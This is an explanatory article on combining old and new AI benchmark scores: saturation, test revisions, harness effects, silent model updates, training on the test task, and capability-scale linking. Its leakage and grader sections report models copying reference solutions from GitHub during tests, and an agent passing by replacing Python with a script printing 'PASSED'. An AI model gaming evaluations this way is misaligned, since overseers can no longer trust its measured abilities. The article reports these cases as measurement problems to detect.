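# Combining older AI benchmark scores with new evaluations of later models

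## What is being combined, and what makes a score old

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A score is the share of tasks that a particular model got right in one run under particular settings. Researchers use scores to compare models and to estimate how fast AI is improving. Estimating the rate of improvement requires results from several years, and these are not directly comparable. Early models have scores on tests that few developers still report, recent models have scores on tests that did not exist three years ago, and the owners of some tests have corrected or replaced them. Combining older scores with newer evaluations means making one estimate from all of these results.

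A score depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to test a model, and changing it can change the result substantially. For example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released with a claimed accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%. It attributes the difference to the evaluation settings but could not say which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompts. Reasoning time matters even more. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 scores 40% on OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, without extended reasoning and 69% with it.

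### Saturation

A test separates models only in the middle of its range. Epoch AI explains that a bad model and a very bad one both score 0%, and a good model and a very good one both score 100%. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, clearly ranks the four sizes of Meta's first LLaMA model, from early 2023, which scored 11%, 21%, 44% and 54%. But GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 92%, 91% and 91%, so near the maximum that the test hardly separates them.

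Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned the idea into an index. They take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth best $s_5$, and divide the gap between them by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

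Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the square root of the number of questions. $S$ is near 0 when the top models' scores are clearly different and near 1 when the gap is within the noise. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the two scores are 95% and 92%. Then $S$ is about 0.86, in the "high" band. Using the full 400 instead of its square root would lower $S$ to about 0.05. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root so that a few enormous test sets would not dominate the results. When they tried the full number, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five bands. The ranking is therefore more robust than their main finding that 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 55% among those more than five years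 old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Leading models' scores can also cluster well below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Their index does not distinguish stagnation from saturation because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling.

A benchmark's true ceiling may be below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model often failed. Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. These make up 16% of the whole test, so a model that failed all the faulty tasks could score at most about 84%.

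Benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, according to Epoch AI, though *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) says it sometimes takes only months. GPQA took longer than most, but by May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) counted it as clearly saturated.

### The missing scores

Developers learn little from running a new model on a saturated test, and many no longer do so. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 56 established benchmarks against eleven model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. No release reported scores on more than two of them, most often MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Two more recent models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, were released with no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The same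 study warns that an omission doesn't always indicate saturation, since a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

Evaluators seldom run old models on the new tests either. Evaluation costs money, and Epoch AI says its top priority is to track the state of the art. The results would also often be uninformative. For instance, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0%, rounded to the nearest percentage point, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

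The table shows the result for three models and three tests in Epoch AI's data. A dash means the data have no score.

| Model and release date | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B, July 2023 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort), August 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 have no test in common. GPT-4 connects them because it was tested on GSM8K, like Llama 2, and on OTIS Mock AIME, like GPT-5. The connection to GPT-5 is weak, though, because GPT-4 scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. A score so close to zero shows that GPT-4 was much worse than GPT-5 at these problems but gives little idea of how much worse.

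Larger collections also have gaps. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. After they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, 23.3% of the remaining pairs had a score. Even then, the largest group of models with complete results on ten benchmarks contained seven models.

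To compare models across such gaps, researchers need a scale that is not tied to any single test. One such scale is latent capability, a number that cannot be observed directly and is estimated for each model to best fit its scores on many tests. It resembles a chess player's Elo rating, which summarises results against different opponents. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its version of the scale.

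The other scale is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. A two-hour horizon at 50% means that the model should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

### Three dates

A score can be called old because of when the benchmark came out, when the model came out, or when someone ran the test (the measurement date). These dates can be far apart, as with GPT-4's 1% in the table. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the questions come from mock contests for 2024 and 2025, so the test must have been run well over a year after the release. The only date Epoch AI's data give for the result is the model's release date, 14 March 2023. Someone who discounted the score by that date would be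 discounting a fairly recent measurement of an old model.

The distinction matters because a released model does not change while its weights (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour) stay fixed. If an evaluator ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 again under the same conditions, the result should be the same apart from chance. The score therefore does not become outdated the way an opinion poll does when people change their minds. If it becomes less useful, the cause must lie outside the model, and each of the three dates suggests a different possible cause.

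The benchmark's age mostly affects the scores of newer models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a correctly computed high score can become less meaningful over time, because fewer of the questions still separate the leading models. This is a good reason to distrust a small lead on GSM8K today, but it doesn't affect the LLaMA scores of 2023, which were spread over the middle of the range. Leaked answers are also more of a problem for later models, since a model cannot have trained on questions written after its training ended. SWE-bench is one exception, because it took its tasks from public code that was available for training before the benchmark existed.

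An analyst can use a model's release date to place its score on a timeline, but not to judge the quality of the measurement. Looking up the date by product name can also give the wrong one, because developers sometimes release new weights under an existing name. For example, the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, and the September version scored 23%.

The measurement date shows which version of the test the model took. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025 (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Epoch AI then re-ran only some recent, strong models. In January 2026 it fixed a fault in the grader and another in the wording of a problem, and adjusted the affected scores. A much larger revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according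 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

The connection to the model can fail too. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, it solved one, for a score of 2%. Network errors and timeouts affected eight others, and the scoring rules generally counted such cases as wrong. These problems with the run are a good reason to give the score less weight, but that reason applied as soon as the run ended and does not depend on the score's age.

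### Two tasks that need opposite treatment

Whether an old score deserves less weight also depends on the question being asked. For example, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% on OTIS Mock AIME. Four months later, its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 22% without extended reasoning and 58% with the largest reasoning budget in Epoch AI's data.

For someone estimating a trend across models, the 9% is a data point about late 2024 and should keep its full weight if the measurement was sound. A later model's score can't replace it. Giving early scores less weight means basing the trend on a shorter period, which makes its slope less certain and makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up.

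The 9% comes from a different model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is some evidence about how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score, since the two models come from the same developer and probably have much in common, but it would have been a poor forecast. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) states the general problem. When a model has no results on a test, the estimate has to come from that model's results on other tests and from other models' results on this one. A predecessor's score is one of those results, and it should lose influence as successors become less like the predecessor and as fresh results on the new model come in. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a handful of fresh results helped more than adding more historical models.

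An age discount can therefore be right for the new model and wrong for the trend, even when both analysts use the same 9%.

### Four responses to old data

Analysts can keep every result at full weight, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of latent capability, broadly does. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with GSM8K in the same fit as FrontierMath. The ECI leaves out models released before 2023 because their data are too sparse. Keeping every result preserves the long record, but also any faults in the old measurements. Because the fit estimates everything together, a model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added, even if its own scores have not changed.

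Discounting multiplies an old result's influence by a number between 0 and 1, for example one that halves every year. The analyst has to decide whether to measure a score's age from the model's release or from the date of the evaluation. If the run behind GPT-4's 1% took place in January 2025, yearly halving would leave the score with about 8% of its weight in December 2026 counting from the release, and about 26% counting from the evaluation.

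Re-measuring means running the old models again on the current test, as the research organisation METR did when it revised the tasks behind its time horizons. It is the most direct remedy for changes in the test or the harness, but it is expensive and requires access to the old models. Some models were never open to outside evaluators, which is why Epoch AI has no results of its own for Google's PaLM. Epoch AI re-ran only the strongest models after raising its token budget, so recent models in its series had ten times the token budget of earlier ones.

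Restarting the scale means beginning a new series with the new tests and comparing models only within it. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, has restarted in this way with new versions. OpenAI did much the same with a single test when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The new series is consistent, but it can't be linked to earlier results unless enough models have scores on both the old and new tests. In practice, evaluators mix this response with others. Epoch AI's index, for example, uses only the newer FrontierMath score when a model has both, but keeps the older score, rescaled to allow for the known errors, when a model has no newer one.

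## Checking whether an old score still measures the same thing

Before choosing one of these responses, an analyst has to find out whether the old and new scores measure the same thing. The questions, the grader, the harness, or the model behind a name may have changed. A model may also have had access to the answers, or its developer may have published only its best result. It makes sense to check the questions first, because a changelog usually records changes to them, and what the developer chose to publish last, because outsiders can rarely confirm it.

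### Changed questions: the FrontierMath revision

When Epoch AI launched the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. The errors hardly mattered because no model they tested solved more than 2% of the problems, and a wrong answer key doesn't lower a model's score on a problem it would have failed anyway.

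The errors mattered more as models improved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that at least one model had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, allowed for 10% to be cautious, and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released version 2 on 12 June. According to its changelog, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) and 12 in Tier 4 (research level), and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. The corrections and removals affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. According to *FrontierMath Was Supposed to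 Be the Wall*, a newsletter commentary by abvx, many of the errors were apparently slips such as a lost minus sign, an off-by-one error or a mistake in the checking code.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on both versions but all scored higher on version 2. Combining scores from the two versions in one series would therefore badly overstate progress. On version 1, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a news site that could not confirm who had run the test. On version 2, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% and 88%, an apparent gain of 35 points on Tiers 1–3. But according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), GPT-5.4 Pro, the predecessor of GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 82.5% on those tiers of version 2, only 4.5 points below Fable 5. Unless GPT-5.5 Pro was much worse than its predecessor, most of the 35 points come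 from the corrected questions. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.5%, so Fable 5 has a large lead there even on the same version.

Epoch AI re-ran only some models on version 2 of FrontierMath. It began with "a selection of notable models", including recent Claude Opus models, and said Fable 5 and the GPT Pro models would be next, according to the posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. By 18 June, about 30 models had version 2 scores. Older models outside the selection have only version 1 scores.

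Many older models were scored on version 1 of the benchmark and newer models on version 2. The ECI treats the versions as separate benchmarks, so it doesn't assume that 52% on one means the same as 52% on the other. Epoch AI rescales the version 1 scores using error rates of 43% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4. No model enters the fit with both scores, so the ECI links the versions through other benchmarks that the models share.

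The rescaling is approximate. It would raise GPT-5.5 Pro's score from 52% to 91%, higher than Fable 5's score on the corrected test. It assumes that models earned no points on faulty problems and that those problems, once corrected, are no harder than the rest. If either assumption fails, the rescaled score can be too high.

The first sign of a faulty question is often that strong models all fail it, or that several give the same "wrong" answer. Several models correctly solved one public FrontierMath problem as written, but the wording did not match what its author had intended.

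Errors can also make a test too easy. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, repairing 391 and discarding 89. They classified 403 of these 480 tasks as having the kind of fault that makes correct solutions fail, such as tests for behaviour not mentioned in the instructions. Another 56 had leaked solution details or tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, a single error rate is not enough to rescale the old scores.

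### A changed grader

If only the grader was wrong, an analyst can often correct old scores without running any model. Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, each worth about two percentage points because the private set had 48 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved it. The other had a faulty statement, so the stored answers addressed the wrong question and Epoch AI had to re-run the problem. It did this for every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two of them solved it. Leaving out the weaker models saved money but required assuming that they would have failed.

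In coding tests, the grader is a program that can break. Dan and colleagues found that one component of SWE-Bench Pro's grader had dropped failed tests in 47 tasks. The grader also ran in the same environment the agent had just used. A scripted agent got full credit without changing any source code by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

A simple check is to grade the reference solution and an empty solution for each task. The reference should always pass and the empty one should always fail, as they do on the 642 tasks of the revised version. This check will not catch every fault, because a grader that accepts the reference can still reject another correct solution.

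### A changed harness or token limit

Changing the harness usually moves a score by a few points, but for some models the effect is much larger. *ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses and measured how far each result was from that model's average. The standard deviation of these differences was 1.4 points in OpenClaw, the steadiest harness, and 4.7 points in Claude Code. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points below its average in Claude Code, and Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted one statistical model to scores from several benchmarks and estimated a gap of 45 points between the best and worst models and 9 points between the best and worst harnesses.

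A difference in harness can easily account for the score gap between a model and its immediate successor, though rarely for the gap between a very old model and a very new one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also notes that papers present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances.

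*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that the same harness can raise one model's score and lower another's, so subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness won't work. Knowing the harness's name isn't enough either, because the score can also depend on the adapter that connects it to the benchmark. The paper cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The ranking of models may also change between harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated the agreement between different harnesses' rankings of the same models at 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though the lower estimate is very uncertain (its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.58).

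Some apparent harness effects are partly chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on 15 retail tasks. GPT-4o's score varied by 27 points (four tasks) between harnesses, while the noise in a single run was 13 points (two tasks). An analyst should therefore compare a suspected harness effect with the difference between two runs in the same harness.

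When a token limit is too low, the run logs contain a growing share of attempts that reach it. Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath limit tenfold for this reason. If an old model rarely reached the old limit, it probably doesn't need to be re-run. However, the FrontierMath prompt tells the model how many tokens it has, so a higher limit could change how long a model works even if it never came near the old one.

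### A changed model under the same name

DeepSeek has served several versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its evaluation reports. A company can also change the system prompt, safety filters or request routing without changing the weights.

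Few studies have measured this drift. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave OpenAI models the same tasks, predicting a property of materials, over 18 months. GPT-4's error differed from its average by up to 9%, and GPT-3.5's by up to 19%. One large shift happened within a day, after OpenAI changed the service in November 2024. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That result is about conduct and is only weak evidence about benchmark accuracy, but it suggests that a model's name is not enough to identify what someone tested.

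A model's answers also vary when nothing has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, whose 2023 comparison the same paper summarises, found that one version of a model gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions and another to 7.0%. A difference counts as drift only if it exceeds this variation. The surest way to notice drift is to repeat a small fixed test regularly. *GardenBench* (2026) costs under $50 to run and was designed for daily use. For an old score without such a record, the analyst needs the exact version name and the measurement date.

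Published weights remove most of this problem, although the company running them can still affect the score. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another provider, Fireworks, after checking on public benchmarks that it did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service.

### Leaked questions and answers

Old scores can be too high because the model found the answers during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model was credited with solving 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks for which it had copied the reference solutions word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task test.

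In a separate revision of SWE-Bench Pro that Dan and colleagues describe, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance alone would change some results in both directions on a second run, so such a lopsided result is a strong sign of leakage. Run logs give more direct evidence. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

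Leaks through training are harder to detect because outsiders seldom see the training data. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and has access to the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them. One way to test for that would be to compare a model's results on the held-out questions with its results on similar exposed questions.

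### Training on the test task

A newer model can have an advantage even if it has never seen any of the test questions, because its training may have included many questions of the same type, such as multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and do not regard it as cheating. But it affects comparisons between old and new models, because developers have done more of it since late 2023.

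They tested 56 base models (models without the later training that turns them into chatbots) on MMLU and GSM8K, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A model below the threshold $c_e$ only guesses, with accuracy $r$. Above it, accuracy rises with $\log C$ at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

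Then Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and $\theta$ became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. Rankings changed by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. For a given amount of computation, the measured improvement in accuracy since November 2023 shrank to a sixth of its earlier size.

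Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, giving the extra training to only some of the older models produced a gap like the one between older and newer models. In the second, the newer models' advantage on MMLU disappeared when models were scored on the probability they assigned to each full answer instead of being asked to choose a letter. Switching ARC and HellaSwag the other way, to choosing a letter, created an advantage for the newer models. The newer models were mainly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more.

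The evidence is weaker for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test, and the study has no experiment with question format to separate the two effects. The sixfold figure also holds computation constant. Newer models often use far more computation, so total progress was not necessarily six times smaller.

Later work by Wang and Heckel (2026), *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, supports the main finding but shows that the result of equal preparation depends heavily on the training data. One small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative uses one example with a known answer, then trains the model on the test questions themselves, treating its own most common answer as correct. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B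 with extra reasoning training beat the original by 27 points on average, but the gap almost vanished when all the models received the same preparation. Models trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so preparation does not account for every gain.

Training on data that resembles a test may also improve a model more broadly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected training documents that resembled benchmark questions, which improved the models as much as using 2.1 times the computation. When the documents were selected using a varied set of other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat those trained with the usual methods on benchmarks left out of the selection.

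Equal preparation requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most leading models. Someone choosing a model to use doesn't need it, because they want to know what the model can do as released, including any benefit from practice with exam questions. But someone estimating growth in underlying ability should attribute part of an older model's lower scores on such tests to lack of practice.

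### Scores chosen by the developer

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems had changed. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing time. Both scores may be accurate for the setups that produced them. But the best model in Epoch AI's April results scored between 15% and 19%, so a chart that mixed the two sources would show the top score falling in four months.

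An older score may be unreliable if only the developer has reported it, its settings are missing, or an independent result is well below it. Developers may also leave out unflattering results. Epoch AI reduces this risk for the ECI by using its own evaluations and independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. This protection is weakest for early models, because 14 of the ECI's 59 benchmarks rely on developers' reports, and these are mostly older tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. If developers favoured their best results, the early part of the scale is too high and later growth looks slower than it was.

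### Why a lower weight does not remove a bias

Giving a doubtful score less weight is a sensible response to random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low. It does not work for an error in a known direction. Suppose a faulty test made every old score $b$ points too low. If $x_i$ are the correct scores and $w_i$ the weights, the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i (x_i - b)}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} - b$$

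The average is still $b$ points too low, whatever the weights. In a trend, the old end of the line stays too low, so the line is too steep.

Lowering an old score's weight helps somewhat if the same model also has a sound score. If the old score is 20 points too low and both scores start with equal weight, their average is 10 points too low. Halving the old score's weight reduces the error to 6.7 points, and quartering it reduces the error to 4. Reweighting removes the error completely only when the weight is zero, which is the same as dropping the score. Adding 20 points to the old score removes the error and keeps the information.

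Often an analyst can only estimate a range for the error. Gemini 2.5 Pro once scored 10% on FrontierMath after service errors led Epoch AI to mark 21 of 290 problems wrong. Without those errors, the score would have been between 10% and 17%. An analyst who cannot re-run the model should use that range instead of counting the 10% score at half weight.

| Decision | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
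| Keep the score | The test and model are unchanged, or a check shows no difference beyond normal variation between runs | DeepSeek-V3.2 run through Fireworks |
| Correct it | Stored answers can be graded again, or the direction and approximate size of the error are known | The Tier 4 problem with a faulty grader |
| Treat the versions as separate tests | Many questions changed, and many old models have only the old score | FrontierMath versions 1 and 2 in the ECI |
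| Re-run the model | Stored answers cannot settle the matter, and the same model is still available | The Tier 4 problem with a faulty statement |
| Drop the score | The error may be large, nobody can estimate it, and a re-run is impossible | An undated score for "deepseek-chat" with no record of the version |

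## Putting scores from different dates on one scale

Scores that pass these checks still come from different tests. Llama 2-70B's 70% on GSM8K and GPT-5's 27% on FrontierMath may both be sound, but the difference between them is meaningless. Schools and exam boards had this problem long before AI, because students who sit an exam in different years answer different questions. They solve it by linking, which puts results from different tests on one scale using the test-takers or questions that the tests share. To do this, they use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks.

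### From a score to a capability

In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability and $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope $a$ determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Before fitting the curve, Epoch AI rescales the scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, a score of 55% becomes 40%.

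Epoch AI illustrates the slope with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 48% | 49% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 72% | 59% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |

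To get from a score $p$ back to a capability, turn the formula round:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI gives a capability of 145.4 + 4.5, and 59% on WeirdML gives 145.4 + 4.6. Both are about 150, although the percentages are 13 points apart. A model that scored 72% on both tests would get slightly different capability estimates, about 150 from ARC-AGI and 157 from WeirdML.

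The formula also defines a capability point exactly, since a gain of 10 points multiplies a model's odds of success on a test by $e^{10a}$, whatever capability it started from. This factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and a little over 2 on WeirdML. In this sense the scale is linear, and a gain from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 140 to 150. But the steps are equal partly because of the choice of curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve (the line explained 86.8% of the variance and the curve 86.4%).

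### How shared models connect two tests

An invented example shows how linking works. An old test has difficulty 120 and slope 0.1. Models P and Q score 73% and 88% on it, so their capabilities are 130 and 140. On a new test, P scores 27% and Q scores 50%. Q's score puts the new test's difficulty at 140. P is 10 points less capable and scores 27%, so the new test's slope is 0.1. A third model, R, has taken only the new test and scores 73%. Its capability is 150, on the same scale as every model that took the old test.

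If Q were the only shared model, the new test's difficulty would still be 140, but its slope would be unknown. R would be at 145 if the slope were 0.2 and at 160 if it were 0.05. Finding the slope requires at least one more shared model, at a different capability level. Real scores are noisy, so in practice a reliable link requires many more than two shared models.

Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero point or its unit. The predictions stay the same if the analyst adds 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubles all the distances on the scale and halves the slopes. The analyst therefore has to choose two values to hold fixed, called anchors, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty and slope of one old test, WinoGrande, at 0 and 1. The published ECI fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet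 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The 2025 fit and the current version

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible pairs. After fixing WinoGrande's difficulty and slope as the anchor, they had 253 numbers to estimate: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each of the other benchmarks. They used least squares, choosing the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

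Epoch AI replaced this method in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, by Barry and Emilia Álvarez (2026), gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for the change. A Bayesian fit produces a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best value. The published ECI is the average of a model's range, and Epoch AI reports a 90% interval around it.

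Such a fit needs a likelihood, a rule for how probable each possible score is when the capability, difficulty and slope are known. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score $m$, and its standard deviation is

$$2s\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

where $s$ is the benchmark's noise, estimated separately for each benchmark. If $s$ is 0.1, scores typically fall within about 10 percentage points of the expected value when that value is 50%, and within about 3 points when it is 98%. The beta distribution cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these scores to 0.1% and 99.9%.

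The fit starts with almost no assumptions about capabilities and difficulties. It treats slopes and noise as similar across benchmarks and estimates how similar they are from the data. A benchmark with only a few results therefore gets a slope close to the typical one, unless its scores are clearly inconsistent with that.

A model enters the fit only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. If it qualifies, the fit uses all its scores, including those outside that range. Epoch AI's *FAQ* still gives the older rule, which required four scores of any size. The newer rule can exclude new models with results mainly on old tests, since four scores of 97% are no longer enough.

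When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different reasoning efforts, Epoch AI uses the highest. This fits its aim of measuring the upper end of what a model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, and recent models have more chances to benefit because they often come with several effort settings.

### Unequal weights without dates

The ECI fit doesn't use dates, so the same formula applies to a score from 2023 and a score from 2026. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how capability depends on release date, developer or computing power. Some scores still influence the fit far more than others.

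The influence of a score depends on how precisely it locates the model on the scale. When capability rises by a small amount, the expected score rises by $a\,m(1-m)$ per point. This rate is highest at 50% and close to zero near either end. Squaring it and dividing by the variance of the score gives the information that the score carries about $C$:

$$I \approx \frac{[a\,m(1-m)]^2}{4s^2\,m(1-m)} = \frac{a^2\,m(1-m)}{4s^2}$$

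The information from separate scores adds up, and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the total. On a given benchmark, a score's information is proportional to $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0196 at 98%. A score of 98% therefore carries about 8% as much information as a score of 50%, and it would take about 13 scores of 98% to match one of 50%.

The next table applies the formula to two invented tests, an old one of difficulty 120 and a new one of difficulty 150, both with a slope of 0.1. It shows each test's information as a share of that test's information at a score of 50%.

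| Model's capability | Old test: expected score | Old test: information | New test: expected score | New test: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 100% | 5% | 18% |
| 135 | 82% | 60% | 18% | 60% |
| 150 | 95% | 18% | 50% | 100% |
| 165 | 99% | 4% | 82% | 60% |

The old test is too easy for a model at 165, so it has little influence on that model's value, but it keeps its full influence on the value of a model at 120. No analyst had to decide how quickly to discount old results. An explicit age discount would reduce the test's influence on the old models as well.

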